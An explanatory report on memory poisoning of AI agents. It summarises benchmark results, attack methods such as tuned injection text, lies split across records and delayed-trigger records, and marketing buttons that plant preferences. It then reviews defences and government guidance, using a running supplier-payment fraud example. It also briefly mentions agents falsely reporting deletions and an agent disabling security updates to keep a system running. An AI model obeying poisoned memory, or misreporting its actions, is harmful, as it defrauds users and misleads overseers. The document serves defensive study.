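The often-quoted 99.8% is the highest of 24 results and applies when GPT-5.5 writes its own memory and the false memory concerns conversation. Using a separate memory manager, which monitors the conversation and selects what to keep, lowered the rate for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never saved a false memory about tool use, but it acted on 60% of those the researchers supplied. Opus likewise relied on poisoned entries that other software had written.

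Whether the manager retrieved the false memory depended far more on the topic of the later request than on the model. The manager retrieved it for at least 90% of related requests, compared with 3% to 18% of unrelated ones. When an unrelated request did retrieve the memory, the models tended to ignore it. This favours an attacker who wants to misdirect payments to one supplier, because the memory is seldom retrieved or used until somebody asks for that kind of payment.

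Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the stages. In related conversations, the complete attack succeeded 41.0% to 73.9% of the time, depending on the model. The success rate was 3.0% to 66.0% in related tasks with tools and never exceeded 5% for unrelated requests.

The same attacks worked on live products. Through their ordinary web interfaces, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.4) and Claude (running Sonnet 4.6) each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. The researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their tests, so these are not general success rates, but they do show that the laboratory set-up was realistic enough for its results to carry over.

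These figures may not apply equally to other products. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools to it in the style of Claude or Gemini, so the rates depend on both the model and the software around it. The attack templates also came from a long search. A simpler attack, which hid the false memory in an invented user review, worked 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5 when the model wrote its own memory, though it worked 79.0% of the time on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

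### How poison spreads and fades

An agent's memory keeps changing after an attack as the agent does new work and saves notes. MemoryDojo follows one piece of poisoned data through this process. Yang and colleagues joined tasks from AgentDojo into sequences, with a separate session for each task and one memory shared across the sequence. The main test used 93 sequences, each with 3 to 35 sessions in a single setting, such as banking or office work. The attack text appeared once, in a tool result during the first session.

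The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems. For most columns, a language model first tuned the attack text to the memory system over several rounds of trial runs. The last column shows results without tuning.

| Memory system | Runs where the agent saved the poison | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that carried out the attack | Runs with at least one such task | Same, without tuning |
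|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% | 24.7% |

The memory systems usually saved the poisoned text, but they differed much more in whether they returned it later. Graphiti saved it in every run, but its search returns short facts about how people and things are related, and the attack text often wasn't preserved in those facts. In a banking run without tuning, Graphiti stored the text word for word but didn't return it. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, so it returned the text in nearly every later task.

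Tuning helped the attacker mostly at the last stage, when the agent acts on the poison it has retrieved. With Letta, the share of later tasks in which the agent retrieved the poison rose only from 65% to 72%. Among those tasks, the share in which the agent obeyed it rose from 24% to 64%.

A security team that watches only the session in which the text arrives could easily miss such an attack. With tuned text and Mem0, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 9.7% of those first sessions, but the attack succeeded later in 39.8% of runs. If the procurement agent behaves normally for a day after receiving a suspicious email, that is only weak evidence that the email did nothing.

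The agent can also copy poisoned data into new memory entries during its normal work. If it pays the thief in June, it may save a record of the payment that includes the false account number. In tests with tuned text, Yang and colleagues found that between 37% and 63% of the tasks that retrieved poison, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one entry written after the first session. The manufacturer may therefore have to find and delete every record that repeats the account number, not just the original note.

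In mixed sequences of up to 60 sessions, the attack affected fewer tasks over time in every system except Letta, where the share stayed at about 15%. Letta keeps part of its memory in the model's input all the time, so an entry that gets into this part doesn't have to compete with newer ones. The same feature can also work against the attacker. When Letta's memory already held about 50 harmless conversations, the poison failed to gain a lasting place there and affected no later task.

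Even a faded attack can do harm, because a thief needs only one wrong payment. With Memora and the same 50 conversations, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45.2% of runs had at least one affected task.

These results come mainly from one model. Yang and colleagues repeated the main test with three others, and the ranking of the memory systems changed somewhat. A-MEM and Memora stayed among the most exposed and Graphiti the least. Each run contained one piece of poisoned data, whereas a real inbox could receive many. The researchers also relied on a language model to judge whether a stored entry still carried the attacker's meaning.

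### Convenience and exposure

Dash and colleagues found a similar contrast between whole agents. Their June benchmark has 3,240 test cases, and they ran OpenClaw and Hermes on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over the types of attack, Hermes saved the malicious entry in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. Once saved, the entry influenced a later session 64.7% of the time in Hermes and 17.4% in OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results shows that the full attack succeeds in about 43% of attempts on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

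Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software and instructions around it. Hermes saves more freely, and it condenses its memory when it reaches 2,200 characters, which an attacker can trigger with one long document. It also gives the model its saved entries in every session. These choices help an agent on long projects because the user doesn't have to repeat things, but they also mean that an attacker's text, once saved, can affect later sessions without being sent again.

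The gap was widest for false statements that contain no command, such as a document describing a fake login page as normal company procedure. Hermes saved these in 64.5% of cases and OpenClaw in 8.3%. False bank account details are also statements of this kind, so if the procurement agent saves whatever suppliers write about themselves, the thief may not need a hidden instruction.

For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the attack text directly in the model's input, labelled as outside data, instead of having the agent fetch it. The label could have made the model more cautious than it would be in practice. Testing only one model is a more serious limit, because the rates in the study by Pulipaka and colleagues varied so much between models.

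### Notes that are harmless one at a time

An attacker can also spread a lie over several messages. The attacker might tell the manufacturer in one email that the steel supplier is changing banks, in another that the old account closes in May, and in a third that there is a new account number for "all suppliers in the group". Each message is plausible, and none alone would redirect a payment. The agent combines them in June, when a request retrieves all three.

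*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a July benchmark unrelated to the May attack of the same name, compares this method with two others. In the simplest, one record contains the whole lie. In the other, a record stays inactive until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month report. The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,227 cases on ten models with three kinds of memory.

Without defences, the poisoned memory produced the attacker's intended result in 62.6% of cases on average. The rate was 45.4% for single records, 51.7% for lies spread over several records and 76.7% for records that take effect only in a particular situation. Lies spread over several records often fail if the search returns only some of them. The rate varied less between models, from 54.7% for GPT-4o to 66.9% for GPT-5. With unpoisoned memory, every model answered more than 91% of the same questions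 correctly.

Poison also worked more often when it arrived through a tool result or a message from another agent than when it arrived in a user's own message. This puts the manufacturer's bookkeeping agent at risk, because it accepts whatever the procurement agent sends it. Memory that stored text in intact chunks was the most vulnerable, and memory that broke text into separate facts was the least, which fits the results for Graphiti.

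The averages depend on how the researchers chose their cases. They generated 12,760 cases, and human reviewers kept those that were realistic, harmful and suitable for storing in memory, so a real attacker's first attempt would often be weaker. The comparison between the three methods is more informative than the overall rate. It suggests that checking each note by itself when the agent saves it will miss many attacks.

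### Attempts outside the laboratory

The best-documented use of memory poisoning so far is marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to plant recommendations in the memories of other people's AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

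Most of the prompts sat behind website buttons that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opened a link to the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included both a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. Some versions tried to save whole paragraphs of advertising to the assistant's memory. Free software, advertised as improving "presence in AI memory", let companies add these buttons without technical skill.

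The runtime can label an email as untrusted, but the text behind the button arrives as the user's own request. A system that trusts everything the user submits would trust the company's text as much as the user's own.

Microsoft's count includes attempts whether or not they succeeded. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The companies were all real businesses, and the report documents no theft. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier.

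Still, small changes could make the method more dangerous. An assistant that treats a website as a trusted source may also trust comments that strangers post there. One prompt also promoted an address that users could easily mistake for a well-known site. The risk is more immediate for a purchasing department that asks an agent to shortlist suppliers, because a planted preference could decide who gets the contract without anyone breaking into any system.

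Security researchers have also reported memory poisoning in business software. Dash and colleagues cite cases involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. These reports establish that products on the market have had the weakness, but not how often criminals exploit it. Victims may also struggle to recognise an attack, since the payment in June looks like any other and the email that caused it arrived three months earlier.

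## Which defences protect agent memory, and how well do they work?

A false bank account costs the manufacturer money only if the procurement agent saves it, retrieves it and acts on it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups most proposed defences by these three steps, and others protect stored entries. The best results so far come from a check just before the action, when ordinary software prevents the agent from basing a payment on a remembered value from an outside source. Filters on what the agent saves stop many crude attacks but often miss plain false statements.

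### Before the agent saves anything

The simplest defence is to keep bank account numbers out of memory. The memory tool could reject any entry that contains one, and the agent would look up each account in the company's confirmed list. The agent could still remember contact names and delivery habits. Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits of this kind as a first line of defence, because vague instructions such as "save relevant information" leave the model to decide what to save.

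The runtime can also ask a person for approval before it saves a memory. The request must show the value and its source, because attackers can exploit a routine "yes". In one attack that Dash and colleagues tested, planted text told the agent to save a false memory once the user gave an ordinary affirmative reply. OpenClaw saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases and Hermes in 76.0%.

Many companies already run prompt-injection detectors, but these catch only some memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.7% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 1.0% of harmless ones. Another, CommandSans, caught 52.3% but flagged 45.0% of the harmless texts. Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped two modestly and made PromptArmor slightly worse. PromptArmor caught 84.4% of attacks with a visible pattern, such as a command to remember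 something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or procedures.

A false bank account number can look like an ordinary fact. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) planted 360 plain false statements in an agent's memory, making up 1.2% of the entries, and the agent's share of correct answers fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A screening system that caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test rejected none of the 360 statements. Karunanidhi argues that no filter can detect such statements from the text alone, because that would require having the true answer.

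A filter can at least compare a new entry with what the agent already knows. Gao and colleagues, whose July benchmark measured lies told in one record or spread over several, tested a consistency check that scores each new entry against trusted ones:

r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u

Here a measures how much the new entry's wording overlaps with that of a trusted entry, s indicates whether a detail such as an email address differs, and u indicates whether the new entry contains words such as "replace" or "switch". The check refuses the entry if r exceeds 0.58. Suppose the check also compares account numbers, and a new note about the steel supplier has a = 0.8, s = 1 and u = 1. The score is 0.36 + 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.91, so the check refuses the note. A genuine change of bank would get the same score, while a false account for a new supplier would pass because there is no earlier record for it to contradict.

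The table shows how often poisoned memory produced the attacker's result under some of the defences that Gao and colleagues compared.

| Defence | Lie in one record | Lie spread over several records | Lie that waits for a situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judges each entry | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
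| Prompt injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Retrieval weighted by source | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Consistency and novelty checks plus weighted retrieval | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check stopped about 90% of the otherwise successful attacks that used a single record, but only 56% of those that spread a lie over several records. It checks the thief's three emails separately, so it cannot detect that a June request will bring them together. The language-model judge's effectiveness fell less, and it stopped about three-quarters of the otherwise successful attacks both for single records and for lies that take effect later.

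Without an attack, agents with these defences answered about 93% of questions correctly, compared with 94.4% for undefended agents. But those runs contained only background notes, which the consistency check admits without inspection, so they did not measure how many genuine updates it would block. Gao and colleagues set the adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless entries, which suggests that the defences could disrupt normal use much more than the small drop in accuracy indicates.

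Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, propose a defence called AM-Sentry for assistants that read email and calendar invitations. A language model scores each candidate memory, and ordinary code decides whether to save it. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the code saves an entry only if it is useful enough and its risk is low enough:

0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4

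t × (1 − o) < 0.6

All scores run from 0 to 1. Usefulness depends on u, the entry's value for future tasks, and r, its reliability. Risk depends on t, which is 1 for an instruction and 0 for a fact, and o, which is 1 if the entry came from the user and 0.5 if it came from a client's email. The steel supplier's bank account is a fact, so its risk is 0 whoever sent it. With u = 1 and r = 0.5, its usefulness is 0.8, and the code saves it.

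At the strictest level, one model answers seven questions about the entry, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that an attacker manipulated the first. On average, agents running on three of the four test models saved 15% of the attack memories at this level, compared with about 98% across all agents without a defence. Agents running on the fourth model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, still saved 77%. Answers in a simulated working week became only slightly less accurate. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

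### While the record is in storage

If a false account gets past these checks, a provenance label can still record that it came from an outside email, provided the label survives when the agent rewrites the content. If the system labels entries by who wrote them, the note saved in March looks like the agent's own work. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) calls this laundering because the summary keeps the harmful content but loses the evidence of its source.

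*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) limits an entry's authority according to its origin when it is saved, and later summaries inherit that limit. Such a system also has to withstand attackers who get a trusted tool to repeat a false account or plant several sources that seem to confirm one another.

Confident wording should not increase the trust given to a memory entry. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident false statement receives a high trust score when software judges trust from content. Its remedy is to use the lower of the source score and the content score. If an outside email scores 0.2 as a source and its content scores 0.9, the entry gets 0.2.

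Trust labels can lead agents to ask users for the same details again when memory software merges old notes. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, ran six current models through 60 simulated sessions of office work that mixed planted details, such as false payout accounts, with genuine ones. In one version, the software could merge the user's own statement with an untrusted note on the same topic. The merged entry became untrusted and later expired, so careful models asked for the detail again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user concerned details the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate ended these repeated questions.

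Companies can also separate memory by user or by task. The attack by Dong and colleagues depended on a memory that all users shared, so a separate store for each user would have blocked it. Separate user stores would do little against the steel fraud, because the agent saved the thief's details while working for the company. Separation by task would help more. The agent could keep notes from supplier mail in a store that it never opens during payment sessions, although it would then miss a supplier's genuine request to delay a payment.

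Digital signatures instead detect changes made after an entry is saved. The runtime can sign each entry when it saves it, and the signature check will fail if someone without the key later edits the entry. But in March the runtime itself would have signed the note containing the false account. In June the signature would correctly show that nobody had altered the note since then, but it would not show that the account belongs to the steel supplier.

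Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested this difference on three simulated attacks. Signatures on their own stopped an attack modelled on AgentPoison, in which the attacker adds records to the store, but failed against planted records of past tasks and against a false entry that the agent had derived from outside text. MemLineage, which stopped all three attacks, also records which earlier entries influenced each new one and refuses sensitive actions that depend on an outside source. The test used scripted behaviour instead of a live model, so it shows that the mechanism works but not how often attackers would beat it.

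Estimating influence is the difficult part. MemLineage gives each link between entries a weight and passes on the untrusted label only when the weight exceeds a threshold. Each further summary can make the link look weaker. In one simulation, a threshold of 0.30 was low enough to label a note one step from its source, but labelling a note five steps away required a threshold of 0.10. A lower threshold catches more disguised poison but is also likely to label more harmless notes untrusted.

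An expiry date limits how long a false record can stay in memory. If untrusted notes lasted 60 days, the thief's account from March would be deleted before the June invoice, though the thief could send it again in May. Expiry has to cover the agent's own notes as well as raw emails. When Motwani applied it only to word-for-word tool output, the results were the same as with no defence, because the planted details survived in the notes.

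Genuine information can also become dangerous when it goes out of date. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier document whose payment instructions are valid only until June 30. If the agent saves the instructions without the expiry date, it may use them for an invoice on July 13 and pay an obsolete account.

### When the agent retrieves a record

Memory software usually ranks entries by how closely they match the request, so a false note can rank as highly as a true one. An obvious improvement is to add points for trusted sources. Leaving out some smaller terms, the system that Karunanidhi tested used this formula:

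score = wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

The weights wₛ and wₜ set how much each part counts. Trust is 0 for outside text and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. A trusted record therefore outranks a false one only if the false record's advantage in similarity is less than 0.7 × wₜ / wₛ. With the original weights, that limit was

0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175

The false statements copied the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32. The defence therefore raised accuracy only from 30.0% to 31.7%. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the limit to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

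The stronger setting can also keep correct information from the agent. Karunanidhi ran another test with no attack, where the correct information came from an untrusted source. The agent answered 85.8% of questions correctly without the trust term and 4.2% with it, because none of the correct records reached the model. If a new supplier's delivery terms existed only in an email, the procurement agent might never find them. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of retrieved text that may come from outside, instead of subtracting points from each outside entry, but has not built this.

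AM-Sentry has a language model discard retrieved entries that contradict trusted ones, contain commands from untrusted sources or make outside claims that nobody can verify. Combined with the strictest policy on what gets saved, this cut the average success rate of the whole attack to under 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. Without defences, the average was about 60%.

In the steel supplier example, this comparison works only while memory still contains the correct account from a trusted source. Counting how many records agree would be dangerous, because the thief can send several matching emails and the agent's own record of a fraudulent payment would add another matching record.

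### When the agent acts

Even if every earlier defence fails, the runtime can refuse to let memory alone authorise a payment. Motwani tested a version with these rules:

- A value the user stated takes priority over any other.
- An untrusted memory cannot start an action.
- If a requested action would use an untrusted value, the runtime shows the value and its source and asks the user to confirm.
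- Once the user approves the value, the runtime treats it as the user's own statement.

The table shows how often a planted detail later caused a wrong action under these rules, with no defence, and with labels that the model could read but nothing enforced. The simulated user approved one in ten false values.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
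| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

When trusted and untrusted entries were both in view, every model that used one preferred the trusted entry. The failures occurred when only untrusted information was available or when merging had already corrupted the trusted entry. Labels alone could be enough for a company that chose the right model, but the model's next update might behave differently, and enforcement removes that uncertainty.

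With enforcement, the remaining weakness is the user who approves confirmations. Llama's few failures all involved a confirmation that the simulated user had approved, and the failure rate rose to 15.3% when that user approved half of the false values. As with endorsement in Prudentia, one careless click makes the thief's account trusted, and it then stays in memory for every later invoice. The confirmation should therefore include phoning the supplier to check the account.

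Motwani's test used simple attack texts that were not tailored to the defence, so the attack success rates for no defence and for labels alone are probably too low. The enforced rules, like those of CaMeL and FIDES, don't depend on how an attack is worded.

The check should apply to each detail of a payment, as it does under information flow control. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* ties the recorded source to the specific arguments of a tool call, so that one trusted note cannot make another count as trusted. The agent could still use untrusted notes for harmless work, such as drafting a reply about delivery dates.

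### Does a safe memory still help?

Strict rules can make memory pointless, because many of the facts worth keeping come from outside sources. Gao and colleagues tested a system that refuses every new entry. It blocked all the attacks, but the agent was right on only 2.2% of tasks that needed a genuine update. Motwani cites a less strict defence from Cerruti and colleagues, who filtered memory by source and saw legitimate actions fall from 93% to 53%.

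A cautious model can cause similar losses without any added defence. In Motwani's test, GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payout accounts it received in outside documents, although it saved most of the contact addresses.

Motwani's results give a more encouraging answer. With no attacker present and the rules enforced, every model completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user, down from between 89% and 100%. Each run had 15 genuine outside facts and 105 requests that depended on a known detail, and the agent had to consult the user once about each fact:

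15 / 105 ≈ 14%

The amount of confirmation work therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent uses, not how often it uses them. If the manufacturer has 200 suppliers, someone must confirm 200 accounts once, and again whenever a supplier changes banks. With labels but no enforcement, the careful models asked more questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 completed only 70% to 75% of requests without asking, largely because merging made them repeat questions.

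This trade-off makes sense for bank account details, which rarely change and can cost the company a lot if they are wrong. It makes less sense for an agent that tracks hundreds of daily prices from outside websites, because each confirmation would soon be out of date. Motwani's simulated user also knew every answer immediately, whereas a busy manager might copy the account number from the same fraudulent email. The company can reduce the burden by enforcing the rules only for payments, contract changes and messages that contain confidential data. A false delivery date could still cause a delay, but the company may be willing to accept that risk.

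### Finding and removing the poison

Deleting the false account is easy if the manufacturer can find every copy. At the end of each run, Motwani told the system to withdraw all the documents that contained planted details. Without labels, the agent's notes didn't record their sources, so 67% to 93% of the planted items a model had saved stayed in memory. With labels, none did.

That test did not measure how much genuine information was deleted along with the poisoned content. The labels applied to whole sessions, so withdrawing the thief's email could also delete a correct delivery address noted in the same session. *MemSecBench* counts a repair as successful only if the false content is gone or harmless and every required genuine memory survives. Across 24 combinations of agent, model and memory software, repairs met this standard in 56.1% of the successfully poisoned cases. Changing only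 the memory software could change the rate by up to 41.3 percentage points, so a company should test recovery before it chooses a product. The researchers inspected the stored memory after each repair, because an agent may report that it has deleted something when it hasn't.

Yang and colleagues found that agents copy poison into new entries, so a thorough search for it is essential, though they did not test defences. A lie spread over several emails is harder to remove because the manufacturer has to find each piece. When Gao and colleagues kept the planted records out of retrieval, between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers became correct, which suggests that models usually recover once they can no longer retrieve the poison.

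Keeping older versions of the memory also makes recovery possible. The manufacturer could restore the copy from the day before the thief's email, which would remove the false account and everything the agent later derived from it, but also three months of genuine notes. If the log records the source of each later entry, staff can add back the ones that don't depend on the email. MemLineage keeps such a log, in which nobody can rewrite past entries without being detected, and it marks deleted entries instead of erasing their history.

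For the steel fraud, the manufacturer should first block payments to the suspect account and stop the agent from writing to memory. Staff can then trace every entry derived from the March email and search all records for the account number, in case the agent copied it without a label. They also need to search the bookkeeping agent's records, because repairing the procurement agent's memory would not change them. After restoring the correct account from the confirmed list, staff should switch off real payments, ask the agent to prepare a test payment, and check where the money would go. They also need to contact the bank, because cleaning the memory does not reverse the payment made in June.

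## What does government guidance say about identity, privilege and memory?

Cyber security agencies in five countries have published detailed advice on identifying agents and limiting their access, but very little about agent memory. NIST's concept paper and August 2026 blog post on agent identity don't mention memory. All of this advice is voluntary.

### Five kinds of risk

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on May 1. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The six agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing security programmes, because an agent is still software running on ordinary computers and networks. They sort the risks into five categories and illustrate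 each one.

| Category | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than it needs, or an attacker acts under its identity | An attacker who controls a minor tool gets a procurement agent to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the agent up badly | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and an attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
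| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and later agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an outcome | Several agents share the work of approving a payment, and their logs don't show which one made the mistake |

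The agencies class identity spoofing as a privilege risk, much as OWASP's Top 10 combines the two in ASI03, but they add that identity is "every bit as important as privilege". They class prompt injection as a behaviour risk. The steel fraud would fall into at least three categories: the hidden instruction is a behaviour risk, the agent's power to pay any account is a privilege risk, and a log that records the payment as routine is an accountability risk.

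### An identity for every agent

The agencies want developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They warn that monitoring tools may miss a thief who copies an agent's key, because the tools look for unusual behaviour and the thief's requests appear to come from a trusted agent.

Each organisation should also keep a trusted registry that links every agent to its approved role. The organisation's systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, and staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. At the manufacturer, this comparison might reveal a test agent that a developer forgot to switch off, or a retired agent whose key still works.

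Keeping the registry accurate is harder when agents start sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes. The periodic comparisons the agencies ask for could miss these sub-agents. Unless software registers sub-agents automatically, developers will be tempted to let them use the parent agent's key, which the registry should prevent. Sharing identity records between organisations is harder still. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged that the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its own agencies.

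Before each privileged call, the agent should prove its identity with a fresh cryptographic proof. A central policy decision point should then check identity and authorisation for every request. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and they say credentials in general should expire when the job is done. To pay a $40,000 invoice, the procurement agent would sign a new proof, get a decision on that payment, and lose the permission afterwards. This would stop a thief from reusing an old login and the agent from relying on an earlier approval.

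These recommendations leave unclear whose permissions the decision point should check. The agencies describe the confused deputy problem twice, and their example of an agent that deletes firewall logs involves a user outside the privileged IT group. But none of their recommended practices explicitly requires checking the requesting user's permissions as well as the agent's. The closest is a short instruction to verify the caller's identity against a user or agent group. A company could give every agent its own key, check every request centrally, and still let a buyer pay invoices through the procurement agent. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues is clearer because it requires the receiving system to consider both the user and the agent.

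Alongside the ban on agents changing their own privileges, the agencies recommend dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". The manufacturer could have a Reader open supplier mail without access to payments, and an Actuator make payments without seeing the mail. This division would fail if the Reader could pass bank account details to the Actuator unchecked, so the agencies also want strict controls on what one agent hands to another.

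Other recommendations depend on detecting unusual behavior. The agencies suggest giving each agent a trust score that falls when it behaves abnormally, and automatically restricting its permissions when it does something unexpected. Both could limit the damage from an agent that suddenly starts deleting records. But in the steel fraud, the agent saves a supplier's details and later pays that supplier's invoice, as it does every month, so its score would probably stay high.

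### Four mentions of memory

The agencies mention agent memory four times:

- as one of the parts of an agent;
- as a component that attackers may exploit;
- as a source of text for the model's input, which exposes the model to prompt injection;
- as something to monitor, along with user prompts and tool calls.

They have no entry for memory poisoning, and they don't advise organisations on what an agent may save, who may write to its memory or how to remove a false record. They use "data poisoning" to mean corrupted training data that degrades or biases the agent's decisions. The steel fraud involves no training data. If the manufacturer investigated using this definition, it might ask the model's developer about the training set and never open the supplier notes.

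Memory poisoning was already well known when the agencies wrote their guidance. OWASP had listed it as T1 in February 2025, and the agencies' headings for privilege compromise and identity spoofing closely match T3 and T9 in the same list. The agencies also tell organisations to consult OWASP and MITRE ATLAS when deciding which attacks to plan for, and their further reading includes OWASP's Top 10 for agents. A diligent security team would therefore find memory poisoning by following the references. The agencies caution that ATLAS focuses on flaws in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents, but ATLAS had added an entry for poisoned agent memory seven months before the guidance.

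Some of the general recommendations would still help. For example, the agencies write that LLM agents should consider how far they can trust a data source when they make decisions, but this leaves the judgment of trust to the model. Motwani found that some models act on planted details even when they can see trust labels, so the guidance would be stronger if it recommended that the runtime enforce the labels.

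The agencies also recommend confirming critical facts against multiple sources. That would stop the steel fraud if one source were the company's confirmed list of bank accounts, but not if the agent only compared its own notes with a second email from the thief.

Monitoring memory is more useful after an attack than during one. Saving a supplier's bank details in March looks routine, so it is unlikely to trigger an alert. In June, though, a log of what the agent saved and retrieved would let investigators trace the payment back to the email.

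The agencies also recommend keeping earlier versions of a system, so that staff can return to "known-good agent behaviours". The manufacturer's saved versions would have to include the agent's memory. If the manufacturer restored only the model and its standing instructions, the agent would keep its current notes and go on paying the thief.

### Should agents do only low-risk work?

In their introduction, the agencies write that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Their conclusion is less restrictive. It recommends deploying agents in stages, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", which allows organisations to move on to riskier work.

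The detailed recommendations fit the second version better. The agencies call for both human approval and agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions, and an agent confined to low-risk work would need neither. CISA's announcement omits the low-risk limit and instead warns against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Under the strict version, the manufacturer's procurement agent could not approve payments and probably could not read contracts, since suppliers' prices are confidential. It might be limited to answering questions about delivery dates. Under the staged version, it could start with those questions, then prepare payments for a manager to approve, and eventually pay small invoices to confirmed accounts by itself.

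The argument for the strict version is that nobody can yet show convincingly that an agent is safe. The agencies observe that test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so reliable validation is "nearly impossible". CAISI's hijacking tests support this view, since new attacks usually beat a model that had looked resistant. A company that gives its agents only low-risk work can be badly wrong about its defences without losing much. It may not even need an agent. The agencies suggest first considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. If the steel invoice is the same every month, a short script could compare it with the contract.

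The case against limiting agents to low-risk tasks is that organisations have already gone further. The agencies themselves observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The use cases that Booth and colleagues propose for NIST's project include agents that take security actions and agents that deploy software, neither of which is obviously low-risk. Reliable figures are scarce. SC Media's *AI agents make identity the front line of enterprise security* (2026) puts the number of agents "in the thousands", but the article covers an event held by SailPoint, which sells identity software. Advice to avoid such agents doesn't help an organisation that depends on them to make them safer. A strict ban may also lead employees to lend their own passwords to agents that the company doesn't know about.

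A further difficulty with both versions is that a task's risk depends more on the agent's access than on its job description. The ServiceNow agent that Costello manipulated was meant to categorise support tickets, which sounds harmless, but it could recruit another agent that changed records. An organisation should therefore ask what each agent could do if an attacker controlled it. By that test, an assistant that summarises email and can read every mailbox may be more dangerous than an agent that pays invoices up to $500 to confirmed accounts.

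This favours the staged version, but with a different basis for extending access. The agencies recommend using continuous evaluation to decide when an agent is ready for more access. Good test results are a weak reason to extend it, because attackers will try methods that the tests didn't include. It is a better reason that software outside the model now limits what the agent can do with the new access. For example, the manufacturer could let the agent make small payments once the payment system refuses unconfirmed accounts, but should not do so merely because the agent has passed three months of tests.

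### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is working on the narrower question of how organisations can apply existing identity standards to agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds working examples from commercial products. The paper proposes a project and asks for opinions, so it contains more questions than recommendations. Comments closed on April 2, and the paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on November 10. The centre intends eventually to publish a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratory.

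The project would cover identifying agents, authorising them, delegating access, logging what they do, and tracking the data they use. The paper goes further on delegation than the joint guidance does. It proposes linking each user's identity to the agents acting for that user, which would give a payment system the information it needs to refuse the buyer.

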